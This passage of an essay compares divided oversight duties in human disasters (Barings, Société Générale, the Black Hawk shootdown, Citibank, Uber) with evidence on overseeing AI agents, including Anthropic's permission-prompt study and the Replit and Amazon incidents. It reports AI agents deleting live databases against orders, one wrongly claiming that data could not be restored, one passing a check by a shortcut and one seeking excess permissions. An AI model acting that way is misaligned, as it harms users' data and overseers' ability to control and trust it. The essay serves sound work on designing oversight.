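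The people best placed to observe Leeson worked for him, and he relayed their figures to London. Staff in London acted as approvers by sending the money he requested to support his trading. It was unclear who owned the Singapore business. Finance Train's *Barings Bank*, a summary of the inquiry, lists "managerial confusion" alongside the failure of controls.

The missing split explains only part of the failure. London was a second check and could have refused to send the money, but it approved requests on the word of the man who made them. According to the government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1995), the inquiry thought that more thorough tests by the London auditor would probably have revealed how poorly supported the requests were.

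*Case Study* by Pirani, a company that sells risk-management software, describes an internal audit in July 1994 that pointed out Leeson's dual role. Managers did not act on it. The Singapore company's auditor called its controls satisfactory, which the government found hard to reconcile with the lack of separate duties.

Barings' losses had passed £200 million by the end of 1994, but The Independent judged that the bank could still have survived if someone had found them then. For about five months after the audit, separating the two jobs might therefore have saved the bank. An auditor had noticed the problem, but nobody made sure that a manager fixed it.

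### Société Générale: 74 alerts and one source of answers

Société Générale had the separation of roles that Barings lacked. Jérôme Kerviel traded, while the operations, accounting and risk departments checked his work. He still built up a hidden €49 billion bet on share prices in January 2008. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the €1.5 billion his hidden trades had earned in 2007.

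Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's own inspectors, describes how Kerviel hid his bets. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out his real ones, so his overall risk looked small. He often gave the fictitious trades a start date well in the future, because banks did not confirm such trades with the other party until a few days before they began. He then cancelled them before they were due to be confirmed and entered new ones.

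Staff noticed many signs of these trades. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's activities, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud.

| What staff or outsiders noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Trades with no named counterparty or broker, on several occasions in 2007 | Operations staff followed procedure, but did not verify Kerviel's explanations or tell their superiors |
| A mismatch with the clearing broker's records, February 2007 | Settlement staff accepted an email promising that the trade would be cancelled |
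| Gaps of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the accounts of two group companies, June 2007 | Accountants accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty, and did not tell their superiors |
| Repeated breaches of market-risk limits | Risk staff blamed recurring computer problems and checked that the figures returned to normal |
| Questions from the Eurex exchange, including one about 6,000 futures contracts bought in two hours, November 2007 | Compliance staff passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager, who did not react |

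If each of the 39 directly linked alerts had only a 10% chance of exposing the fraud, independently of the others, the chance that 38 of them would all fail would be about 2%. The failures more likely had a common cause. The departments had different records, but when something looked wrong they mostly asked Kerviel about it, or someone who had asked him. He lied, and seven times he backed up his answer with a forged email.

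Staff also treated an alert as a discrepancy to clear, and Kerviel could always clear it by cancelling or changing the trade. Because he used many kinds of fictitious trade, he rarely had to explain himself to the same people, so no one person had to ask why he made so many mistakes. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an article in the trade press, also mentions that controls were fragmented between business units.

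A trading assistant who reported to the operations department, not to Kerviel, relayed some of Kerviel's answers. When colleagues asked the assistant about a discrepancy in July 2007, he got an explanation from Kerviel and repeated it unchanged. The assistant had also entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected collusion but could not question him because of the criminal investigation, and the courts convicted only Kerviel. Even if the assistant was honest, repeating Kerviel's answers would have made them more believable, because they seemed to come from an independent department.

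Some warnings did reach people with the power to act. In April and May 2007, operations staff told two of Kerviel's senior managers that his explanations were inconsistent, and neither manager reacted. Earlier that year, his desk had gone without a manager for two and a half months, although the organisation chart still showed one above him. Kerviel approved the March results of his own main trading account, and by the end of that month his hidden position had reached €5.5 billion.

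A calculation of how much capital the bank needed finally exposed the fraud. In January 2008, accounting staff noticed that eight of Kerviel's trades with one counterparty required an implausible amount, and their questions led to a meeting with him. The bank then contacted the supposed counterparty, so Kerviel could not answer for it, and the counterparty did not recognise the trades.

The inspectors mainly blamed weak supervision by Kerviel's managers and the absence of certain controls, such as a check on cancelled trades. They found that control staff had rarely broken procedure, but had also rarely looked further than it required. They concluded that Kerviel's superiors had not known about the fraud. He has always said they did, and the inspectors' employer had a strong interest in the answer. According to Mediapart, a later report found it "barely plausible" that his direct superior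 was unaware, given all the alerts in 2007.

If the superior did know, the warnings worked and an approver chose to ignore them. An extra observer would not have fixed that. In 2016 a French appeal court cut the damages Kerviel owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's poor controls had contributed to the loss.

### The Black Hawks: several controllers and no warning

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. An AWACS radar aircraft was flying nearby, and its crew was supposed to identify unknown aircraft and warn pilots of threats.

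GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's investigative agency, describes how the people on board divided the work. One controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. A senior director supervised both controllers and reported to a mission crew commander. Another officer, called the airborne command element, monitored the operation on its director's behalf and could order fighters to break off.

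The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks had flown into the zone, but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts to the crew. For about five minutes, the AWACS received signals identifying the helicopters as friendly, until the aircraft were too close together for the crew to tell them apart on the screen. Nobody told the pilots that the contacts might be American.

The organisational scholar Scott Snook, who was a US Army officer, analysed the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). The helicopters were inside the zone but still on the radio frequency for aircraft in transit, so each controller could think the other was responsible for them. Their supervisors could assume that the controllers were dealing with the helicopters. The flight also carried experienced staff to help a crew that was new to the operation, but these staff didn't speak up either. Snook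 compared this with the bystander experiments.

He also described what he called practical drift. Over the three years of the operation, different units had gradually adapted the written rules to suit their own work. This did little harm until one unit had to rely on another following the rules as written.

The officer serving as airborne command element knew about the interception and had the authority to stop it. GAO found that a former commander quoted by the Air Force's accident board was wrong to say that this officer could make no such decisions. The officer testified that he did not intervene because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to an attack and he did not expect them to act so quickly.

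The rules required the pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to him, but they did not. The board's legal adviser told GAO that the pilots had reason to believe he was listening to their conversation with the controller. They could therefore have assumed from his silence that he had no objection, while he thought he still had time because they had not asked him for anything. The same misunderstanding can arise when an approver silently watches a running AI agent that may proceed unless someone objects.

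The two pilots were also supposed to check each other's identification. After a pass of three or four seconds, the lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Iraqi. The wingman replied "Tally two". The lead pilot treated this as confirmation, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. If a second approver writes "seen" beside a deletion request, it could likewise be mistaken for approval.

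The accident board blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the operation's headquarters and ended with the pilots' errors. Nobody was clearly held responsible for the outcome. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the senior director, who was acquitted.

The legal reasoning helps explain why. One investigator advised against charging the AWACS crew with negligent homicide because the pilots' mistake was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen. Another recommended dropping the charges against the wingman because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters. In each case, one person's action reduced a colleague's legal responsibility. Baum and colleagues may be right that moral responsibility is not a pie, but dividing a task can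 still make it hard to hold anyone legally responsible.

### Citibank: three people with the same wrong belief

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and had to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them almost $900 million of its own money, which paid off the loan three years early. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank sued them.

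Judge Jesse Furman's findings of fact, published in February 2021, describe a rule that Citibank staff called "six-eye" approval. A maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed it and an approver released it. The maker and checker worked for a contractor in India, and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. Any of the three could have stopped the payment, so this was a veto design.

The bank's loan software could pay the interest only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to redirect it to an internal account by filling in three fields, called "principal", "front" and "fund". The maker filled in only the first. The checker and the approver both reviewed the entry and thought it was right, although the bank's manual said that all three fields were necessary.

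Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) calls this a "fat finger" mistake, which means pressing the wrong key. A checker would probably have caught that kind of slip. But the maker did exactly what he intended, and the other two would have done the same, so three people gave no more protection against this error than one. Whaley and Kelly describe this kind of misunderstanding among nuclear plant operators.

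The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. Everyone expected the interest to leave, so the warning gave them no new information. A message reading "$900 million will leave the bank" would have contradicted their belief. When the mistake came to light the next day, the approver first suspected a software malfunction because he still believed the fields were set correctly.

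The case was about whether the lenders could keep the money, so Furman did not have to decide how Citibank should have organised its approvals. He ruled for the lenders, partly because he thought it "borderline irrational" for them to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had made so large a mistake. The controls may therefore have made outsiders less likely to question the payment. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 2022, mainly because the loan was not yet due and the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment. It did not dispute how the mistake happened.

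The company with the database could repeat Citibank's mistake if both approvers think "archive" means "move to storage" when in the agent's tool it means "delete after copying the table names". Adding a third approver with the same training would not help, but it might help to show approvers a preview of the result, such as "41,000 customer orders will no longer exist".

### Uber: the second person who was no longer there

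On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, and relied on the human operator to act.

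The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian throughout those 5.6 seconds. She was looking down towards her phone, where her account was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

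Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. Less than five months before the crash, it cut this to one, while other companies such as Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person and that cutting the second person allowed it to run more cars.

The second operator might not have saved the pedestrian, because their main job had not been to watch the road. They sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitored the car's planned path and noted unusual events, so they too might have been looking down at the wrong moment. But their presence could have helped, since few people would watch television at the wheel beside a colleague who could see it and report them.

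Nobody else was watching the operator. Uber's cars had inward-facing cameras, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest, so it knew about the problem. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of this operator. The passenger seat was also empty, so the colleague most likely to report her was no longer in the car.

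The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. The NTSB found that removing the second operator had taken away a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and this time told the second to watch the road as a backup. It also let the car brake in emergencies, switched on the manufacturer's own collision-avoidance system and limited test speeds to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software alone started braking more than four seconds before the original point of impact. Because Uber made these changes together, the later record can't show how much the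 second person contributed.

The operator in the driver's seat bore most of the legal consequences. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had neglected her main duty, but the outcome fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Uber had chosen to rely on one person's unbroken attention to a car that usually drove itself without trouble.

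### Shared misunderstandings and duties that nobody owned

The next table compares who could have stopped the harm and why they didn't.

| Case | Were the duties divided? | Who could have stopped it | Why they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Not in Singapore | The London staff who sent the money | They relied on Leeson's account of what it was for |
| Société Générale | Yes | Kerviel's managers | Staff cleared most alerts without telling them, and they ignored others |
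| Black Hawks | Yes | A controller by warning the pilots, or the airborne command element by order | Each could expect someone else to act, or believe there was still time |
| Citibank | Yes | The checker or the approver | They misunderstood the software in the same way as the maker |
| Uber | No longer | The operator | She was not watching, and nobody was watching her |

Barings and Uber are the best arguments for adding a person, though for different reasons. Leeson had something to hide, so he needed an observer who did not work for him. The Uber operator needed help staying attentive, and a colleague with a laptop might have helped just by being in the car. An extra approver who reviews requests from another office would provide an independent check but do little to keep the first approver attentive.

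In the Citibank case, everyone did their job but shared a misunderstanding, so they reached the same wrong conclusion. On the AWACS, people knew or could have found out that the helicopters were friendly, but nobody treated it as their own job to say so. A company can sometimes tell these two failures apart by interviewing the overseers separately. If they shared a misunderstanding, they will say that the action looked right, whereas if nobody owned the duty, each is likely to say that someone else was handling it.

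Citibank needed information that could have shown its staff they were wrong. Giving one person clear responsibility would have done little, since the approver already had it. The AWACS controllers needed a rule about who warns the pilots when a friendly aircraft crosses from one controller's area into another's, which a second radar display would not have settled.

Société Générale had some of both problems. Control staff shared a false picture because Kerviel supplied the explanations, and no procedure made anyone responsible for adding up the alerts. Better information about a single trade eventually exposed him, and might have done so earlier. Someone assigned to ask why his name kept coming up might also have caught him. For an AI agent, someone should review the pattern of its requests and corrections over several weeks, because each one may look harmless alone.

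The cases also show that requiring approval by default does not prevent every failure. In the helicopter and pedestrian cases, people died because the action went ahead unless someone intervened, and requiring explicit permission to fire might well have saved the helicopters. But Citibank's payment and London's payments to Leeson did require explicit permission. Requiring approval gives people time to think, but that helps only if they have accurate information.

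### Why disasters can't show how often controls work

Three of these five organisations had divided the relevant duties, but we cannot infer from this how often divided duties fail. Inquiries, like ACFE's survey of fraud, leave out cases in which a second person quietly refused a bad payment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 980 of 1,000 banks separate trading from settlement and 20 do not. Over twenty years, 2% of the banks that separate the two jobs suffer a ruinous fraud, as do 20% of those that do not, which makes about 20 banks and 4 banks respectively. Someone who read only the inquiries into these frauds would find that five out of six of the ruined banks had separated the jobs, although separation had cut the risk tenfold.

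GAO's review also describes a successful intervention, which accounts of failures usually leave out. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots in the same operation were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. The airborne command element on duty worked out that it was outside, suspected a trap and told the pilots to stop. The pilots ignored several calls before they obeyed. The role carried the same authority on the day of the shootdown, but that attack was not prevented.

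The officer who stopped them faced criticism that evening, when several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player" and whether officers in his role were too cautious. The director of operations backed him and told the fighter representative that the officer's word was final. The accident board did not know about that instruction when it wrote its report. If the shootdown had not followed, the incident might have left no public record.

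The operation had also flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident, so flights under the same imperfect division of work usually ended without harm. This record doesn't prove that the safeguards were good, because many flights would have been safe without them, and some of the 130 or more mistakes that an Air Force official later counted had probably been routine for months.

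Hindsight also distorts the record. The 39 alerts about Kerviel look damning when listed together, but the staff who handled them did not have that list. The inspectors did not report how many similar discrepancies had innocent causes. If staff dealt with, say, 5,000 over the same period and all but those 39 were harmless, someone who believed every explanation would have been right more than 99% of the time. A rule that sent every discrepancy to a senior manager might have exposed Kerviel sooner, or it might have overwhelmed the managers with false alarms.

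Inquiries also differ in purpose, which affects what investigators blame. Société Générale's inspectors looked for and found malfunctions in the bank's procedures. Furman had to decide who could keep the money. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, while the Air Force's board gathered evidence for possible claims and discipline. Even a thorough inquiry can only estimate what would have happened otherwise. The GAO wrote that it was hard to predict whether the shootdown would have ended differently if the pilots had contacted the airborne command element directly.

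The cases are therefore much better evidence of how a control can fail than of how often it does. One well-documented payment is enough to prove that three approvers can share the same false belief. To estimate how often that happens, the company with the database would also have to record every harmful request that someone refused, who refused it, what made them suspicious, and how many requests the overseers handled in the same period.

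## Evidence from AI agents in use

To estimate how often approvers stop harmful requests, a company has to count both the ones they stop and the ones they let through. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has done this for people working alone to review an agent's commands. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs programs on a user's computer, and for a long time it asked for permission before most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how people and an automated check responded to these permission prompts.

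### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The automated check, a program built on an AI model, judged the same commands.

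| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. If either could have blocked a command alone, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check did by itself.

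The testers would have added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it. In the Stockholm mammogram study, by contrast, the radiologists and the AI seemed to miss different cancers, so each caught some that the other missed.

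The result would be far worse if the person could overrule the check. If every command the check blocked had gone to the tester and run with the tester's approval, only the 137 commands that both blocked would have stayed blocked, slightly fewer than the testers stopped on their own. Many testers would surely have looked harder if they had known the check objected, so 137 is a pessimistic figure. But a company that adds an automated check still has to decide whether its approvers may overturn refusals or only add refusals of their own. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the study did not test how people decide at that point.

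### How much two tired reviewers could stop

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. All the testers worked alone, so the figures for pairs in the next table are calculated on the assumption that one person's misses are independent of the other's.

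| Who reviews the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| One person after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Two people after 50 or more prompts | about 10% |
| One person, whole study | 13.6% |
| One person early in a session | about 17% |
| Two people, whole study | about 25% |
| Two people early in a session | about 31% |
| Automated check | 89% |

A second reviewer nearly doubles the catch rate, but it would take 16 independent reviewers to match the automated check. One fresh reviewer also catches more than two tired ones. If a short break restores people's attention, a company with two approvers might do better to have them take turns, although the study did not test this. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because the testers who had already seen 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through them quickly.

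The testers had no data to lose and could reasonably assume nothing terrible would happen in a test. People protecting their own customers' orders would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was studying its own product, which lets customers run the agent for longer without interruption.

Its data from ordinary use are not much more encouraging. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users have also given up the approver's role. About 62% have at some point skipped the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

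Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do different work.

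Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% catch rate because the testers saw the dangerous command among a stream of routine ones, whereas a request to delete a live database might be the only request an approver sees that day.

### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of permission prompts. A plan is easier to judge because users can compare it with what they wanted, while a single command may be one of dozens and mean little by itself. The difference suggests that an approver should see fewer, larger decisions, described by their results.

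A higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people catch more harm in them. People may reject a plan because it threatens the database or because they dislike the agent's choice of programming language, so a rejected plan may be safe. Anthropic didn't test whether people catch harmful plans, because it planted only dangerous commands. The software company could test this by adding a harmful step to some plans and counting how many of those its approvers reject.

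A plan is also only a description of what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. An approver who did this might agree to "remove unused storage" and never learn which database the agent planned to remove.

The company could combine the two kinds of review. Its approver would see one request to delete three named databases, with the time of each one's last order and the date of its last tested backup, both taken from the databases themselves. The approval system would then allow only those three deletions and require new approval if the agent departed from the plan.

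*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something similar, which it calls batch review. It also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This would leave approvers more attention for riskier requests, but it works only if an agent's record is a good guide to its rare, serious errors. A thousand correct clean-ups of idle storage are weak evidence of how the agent will treat a live database with a misleading label.

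### Checks that leave out the agent's explanation

Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so that the agent can't persuade it. When Anthropic included that material, the check did worse on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The result is about software and comes from only 52 cases, but it fits the advice to give at least one approver the raw facts without the agent's note.

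The check missed 17% of those 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might have said "clean up" without meaning that the agent should delete anything permanently. The user knows best what they meant, so asking "Did you mean to delete the orders database?" may be more useful than asking for permission to run a line of code.

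The check has two stages, and its error rates show the drawback of letting a second reviewer overturn refusals. A quick filter blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower stage then reviews only the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe. This cuts unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%, because an action stays blocked only if both stages flag it. Anthropic accepts more missed dangers so that the agent can keep working. That may be reasonable for editing files, but a company would want fewer misses, even with more unnecessary blocks, when an agent can delete customers' orders.

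Some developers divide duties among several programs, much as accountants divide them among people. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which one program drafts an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the records. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the share of harmful actions that succeeded fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with the system. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

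Separating roles explains only part of the reduction in successful harmful actions. With every control except a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach, 30.8% of harmful actions still succeeded. Adding the sandbox reduced this to 7.7% without requiring anyone to judge whether an action was wise. Jing's result therefore supports limiting an agent's access as well as dividing the approval of its actions. No people took part, so it can't show whether human overseers would benefit from the same division.

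### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Most of the figures so far come from decisions where a person or program had to say yes or no. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe the work around such decisions, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there give agents ordinary research tasks and judge whether a scientist would accept the agents' methods. Passi and Singh distinguish steering an agent beforehand through instructions and limits, monitoring it while it runs, and auditing its work afterwards.

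One task was to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

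A second auditor who compared the same final number with the same accepted range would have passed it too. *Looks Fine to Me* similarly found that its 36 participants kept checking the agent's work, but often in ways that could not reveal a silent defect.

Monitoring can rely on a simple signal if someone with the right expertise chooses it. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't, he could see at a glance that something was wrong. But the plot would not reveal every mistake. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. Similarly, an approver could tell from the number of recent orders that a database is live, but not that an idle one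 holds the only copy of last year's accounts.

The laboratory's team also disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. With sparse instructions, the agent had to work out the method itself, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. Detailed instructions made the run more expensive, and the supervisor worried that they might "smuggle a solution" into the test. Giving away the solution is fine in everyday use, but someone has to know the likely mistakes well enough to write them down. At the software company, this would be the owner's job, long before any approver sees a request.

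The records that overseers would have to read can be very long. In another study that Passi and Singh discuss, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. No approver can read that much for each request, so somebody has to condense it and thereby takes on the relayer's role, even if nobody planned for one.

Passi and Singh conclude that users should not have to oversee agents alone. They want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials, inspect its records or have it redo the work, and to give those people enough time and training. Their fieldwork explains well why a single user struggles, but it doesn't compare single users with teams. A team could struggle for the same reasons if its members had no better view of the agent's work.

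### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in on the rare occasions when they must. People who let an agent write their code gradually become less familiar with the code they have to review. They also have to judge plans, tools and results that arrive faster than anyone can read them, and they fall back on shortcuts such as trusting fluent writing.

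Mitchell and colleagues warn that the decline could reinforce itself, though they have not measured this. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing that way, which would make the next overseer's job harder.

The permission study supports one part of the argument, since people approved more dangerous commands as a session went on. But it covers only single sessions, so it can't show whether reviewers were tired and might recover overnight, or were losing a skill for good, such as the ability to read a database log. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner and comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and shares a co-author, Passi, with *The Oversight Fallacy*,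 so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but Claude Code's users have already adapted in two ways. They examine plans more closely than commands, which seems sensible. Many have also turned off the approval prompts, which is sensible only if something else catches dangerous commands.

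Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose involve dividing the work:

- Different people take shifts, so that nobody reviews requests for too long.
- A second person reviews consequential actions.
- The overseer is someone who doesn't benefit if the agent's work goes through.

Whether approvers have a stake in the task may matter a great deal. Someone who uses a coding agent also approves its actions, and every refusal delays their own work. The testers in the permission study were in this position, so their 13.6% may reflect how people act when they want to get on with a task more than how approvers with no stake in it would act. A company could test this fairly cheaply by planting the same commands for both groups.

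Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and giving overseers who miss them a break or retraining. The results could also serve as the individual feedback that kept partners working in the Berlin experiments. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. If the company used the results to decide promotions, approvers might refuse far too much.

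### Replit: eleven warnings and no veto

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for business software companies. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app by telling the agent what he wanted. According to SaaStr, the agent had received repeated orders to leave the code alone, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

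Lemkin was the agent's observer, its approver and, on the customer's side, its owner, but the agent could act without his approval. SaaStr writes that Replit's system offered no way to enforce a freeze. A second approver could only have added another warning to the eleven already given. Before deciding how many people should be able to refuse, an organisation has to make sure that a refusal stops the agent.

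The agent also relayed information poorly, telling Lemkin that nobody could restore the database. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its answer may have been a guess. A second person could have helped by asking Replit directly whether the database could be restored.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted responsibility. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation. SaaStr also admitted a mistake. It had never imagined that the test and live versions of its app shared one database.

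Replit's main fix was to separate those databases and keep the agent out of the live one by default. It also made backups easier to restore and began adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes adds an overseer. The separation protects the live data even when nobody is paying attention, which adding more approvers can't guarantee. If a second person could have prevented the loss, it would probably have been an experienced developer who checked the agent's access before the project began.

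### Amazon: a second reviewer after the outage

Amazon added a second person to its oversight process after an outage in December 2025, though it disputes much of the press coverage. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, let its AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports employees' claims that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers did not need the second approval that such changes normally require.

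Amazon blames the interruption on "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the report of a second outage at its cloud business entirely false. Its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access".

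Whether the AI or the user was to blame matters less for the division of roles than it may seem, because in both versions the tool had more access than it should have had. Amazon's reply that any tool could have caused the outage is partly right, but too much access is more dangerous with an agent than with an ordinary script. A script deletes only what someone wrote it to delete, while an agent can choose deletion as its own way to solve a problem.

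Amazon's phrase could mean that a colleague reviews each change to a live system, or only who and what may have access to it. Reviewing access would require far fewer decisions and so cause less approval fatigue. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude needed only to read billing data but tried to obtain full administrative control. Anthropic's automated check blocked the request, and a human reviewer could also have spotted the problem by comparing the requested permissions with the task.

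Amazon has good reason to consider peer review useful. But it introduced the review along with other safeguards and gives no figures for outages before and after, so its statement is not evidence that the review works.

A later incident involved bad information more than bad access. In March 2026, Amazon discussed several outages of its shopping website. Amazon says that only one involved AI, and that an engineer in that case followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The tool was in the relayer's position, and the engineer had no sign that the information was old. A second engineer reading the same advice could easily have made the same mistake, but a link to the wiki page with the date of its last update might have warned either of them.

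Outsiders can't determine how much AI contributed to these outages. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents, and also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. The March outages therefore don't provide a second example of added human review.

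### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have compared one overseer with several people in different roles overseeing the same AI agent. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) states that either an individual or a team can oversee an AI system, and names clear roles within the team as one influence on how well they do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists whether overseers work alone or in teams among the choices an organisation has to make. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

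An experiment adapted from Anthropic's method could fill this gap by comparing single reviewers with pairs. If single reviewers stop 13.6% of planted commands and independent pairs stop 25%, the experiment would need about 175 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each partner's catch rate fell by a quarter, as in one of the Berlin experiments, the pairs would stop only about 19%. Detecting that smaller gain would take around 650 single reviewers and 650 pairs, nearly twice as many people as Anthropic hired.

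A chain in which observers pass warnings to relayers would be harder to test with the same commands. If observers noticed only one dangerous command in seven, relayers would have few warnings to pass on, and researchers would learn little about how many get lost. The researchers could instead show some observers an obviously dangerous command and track the warning through the chain.
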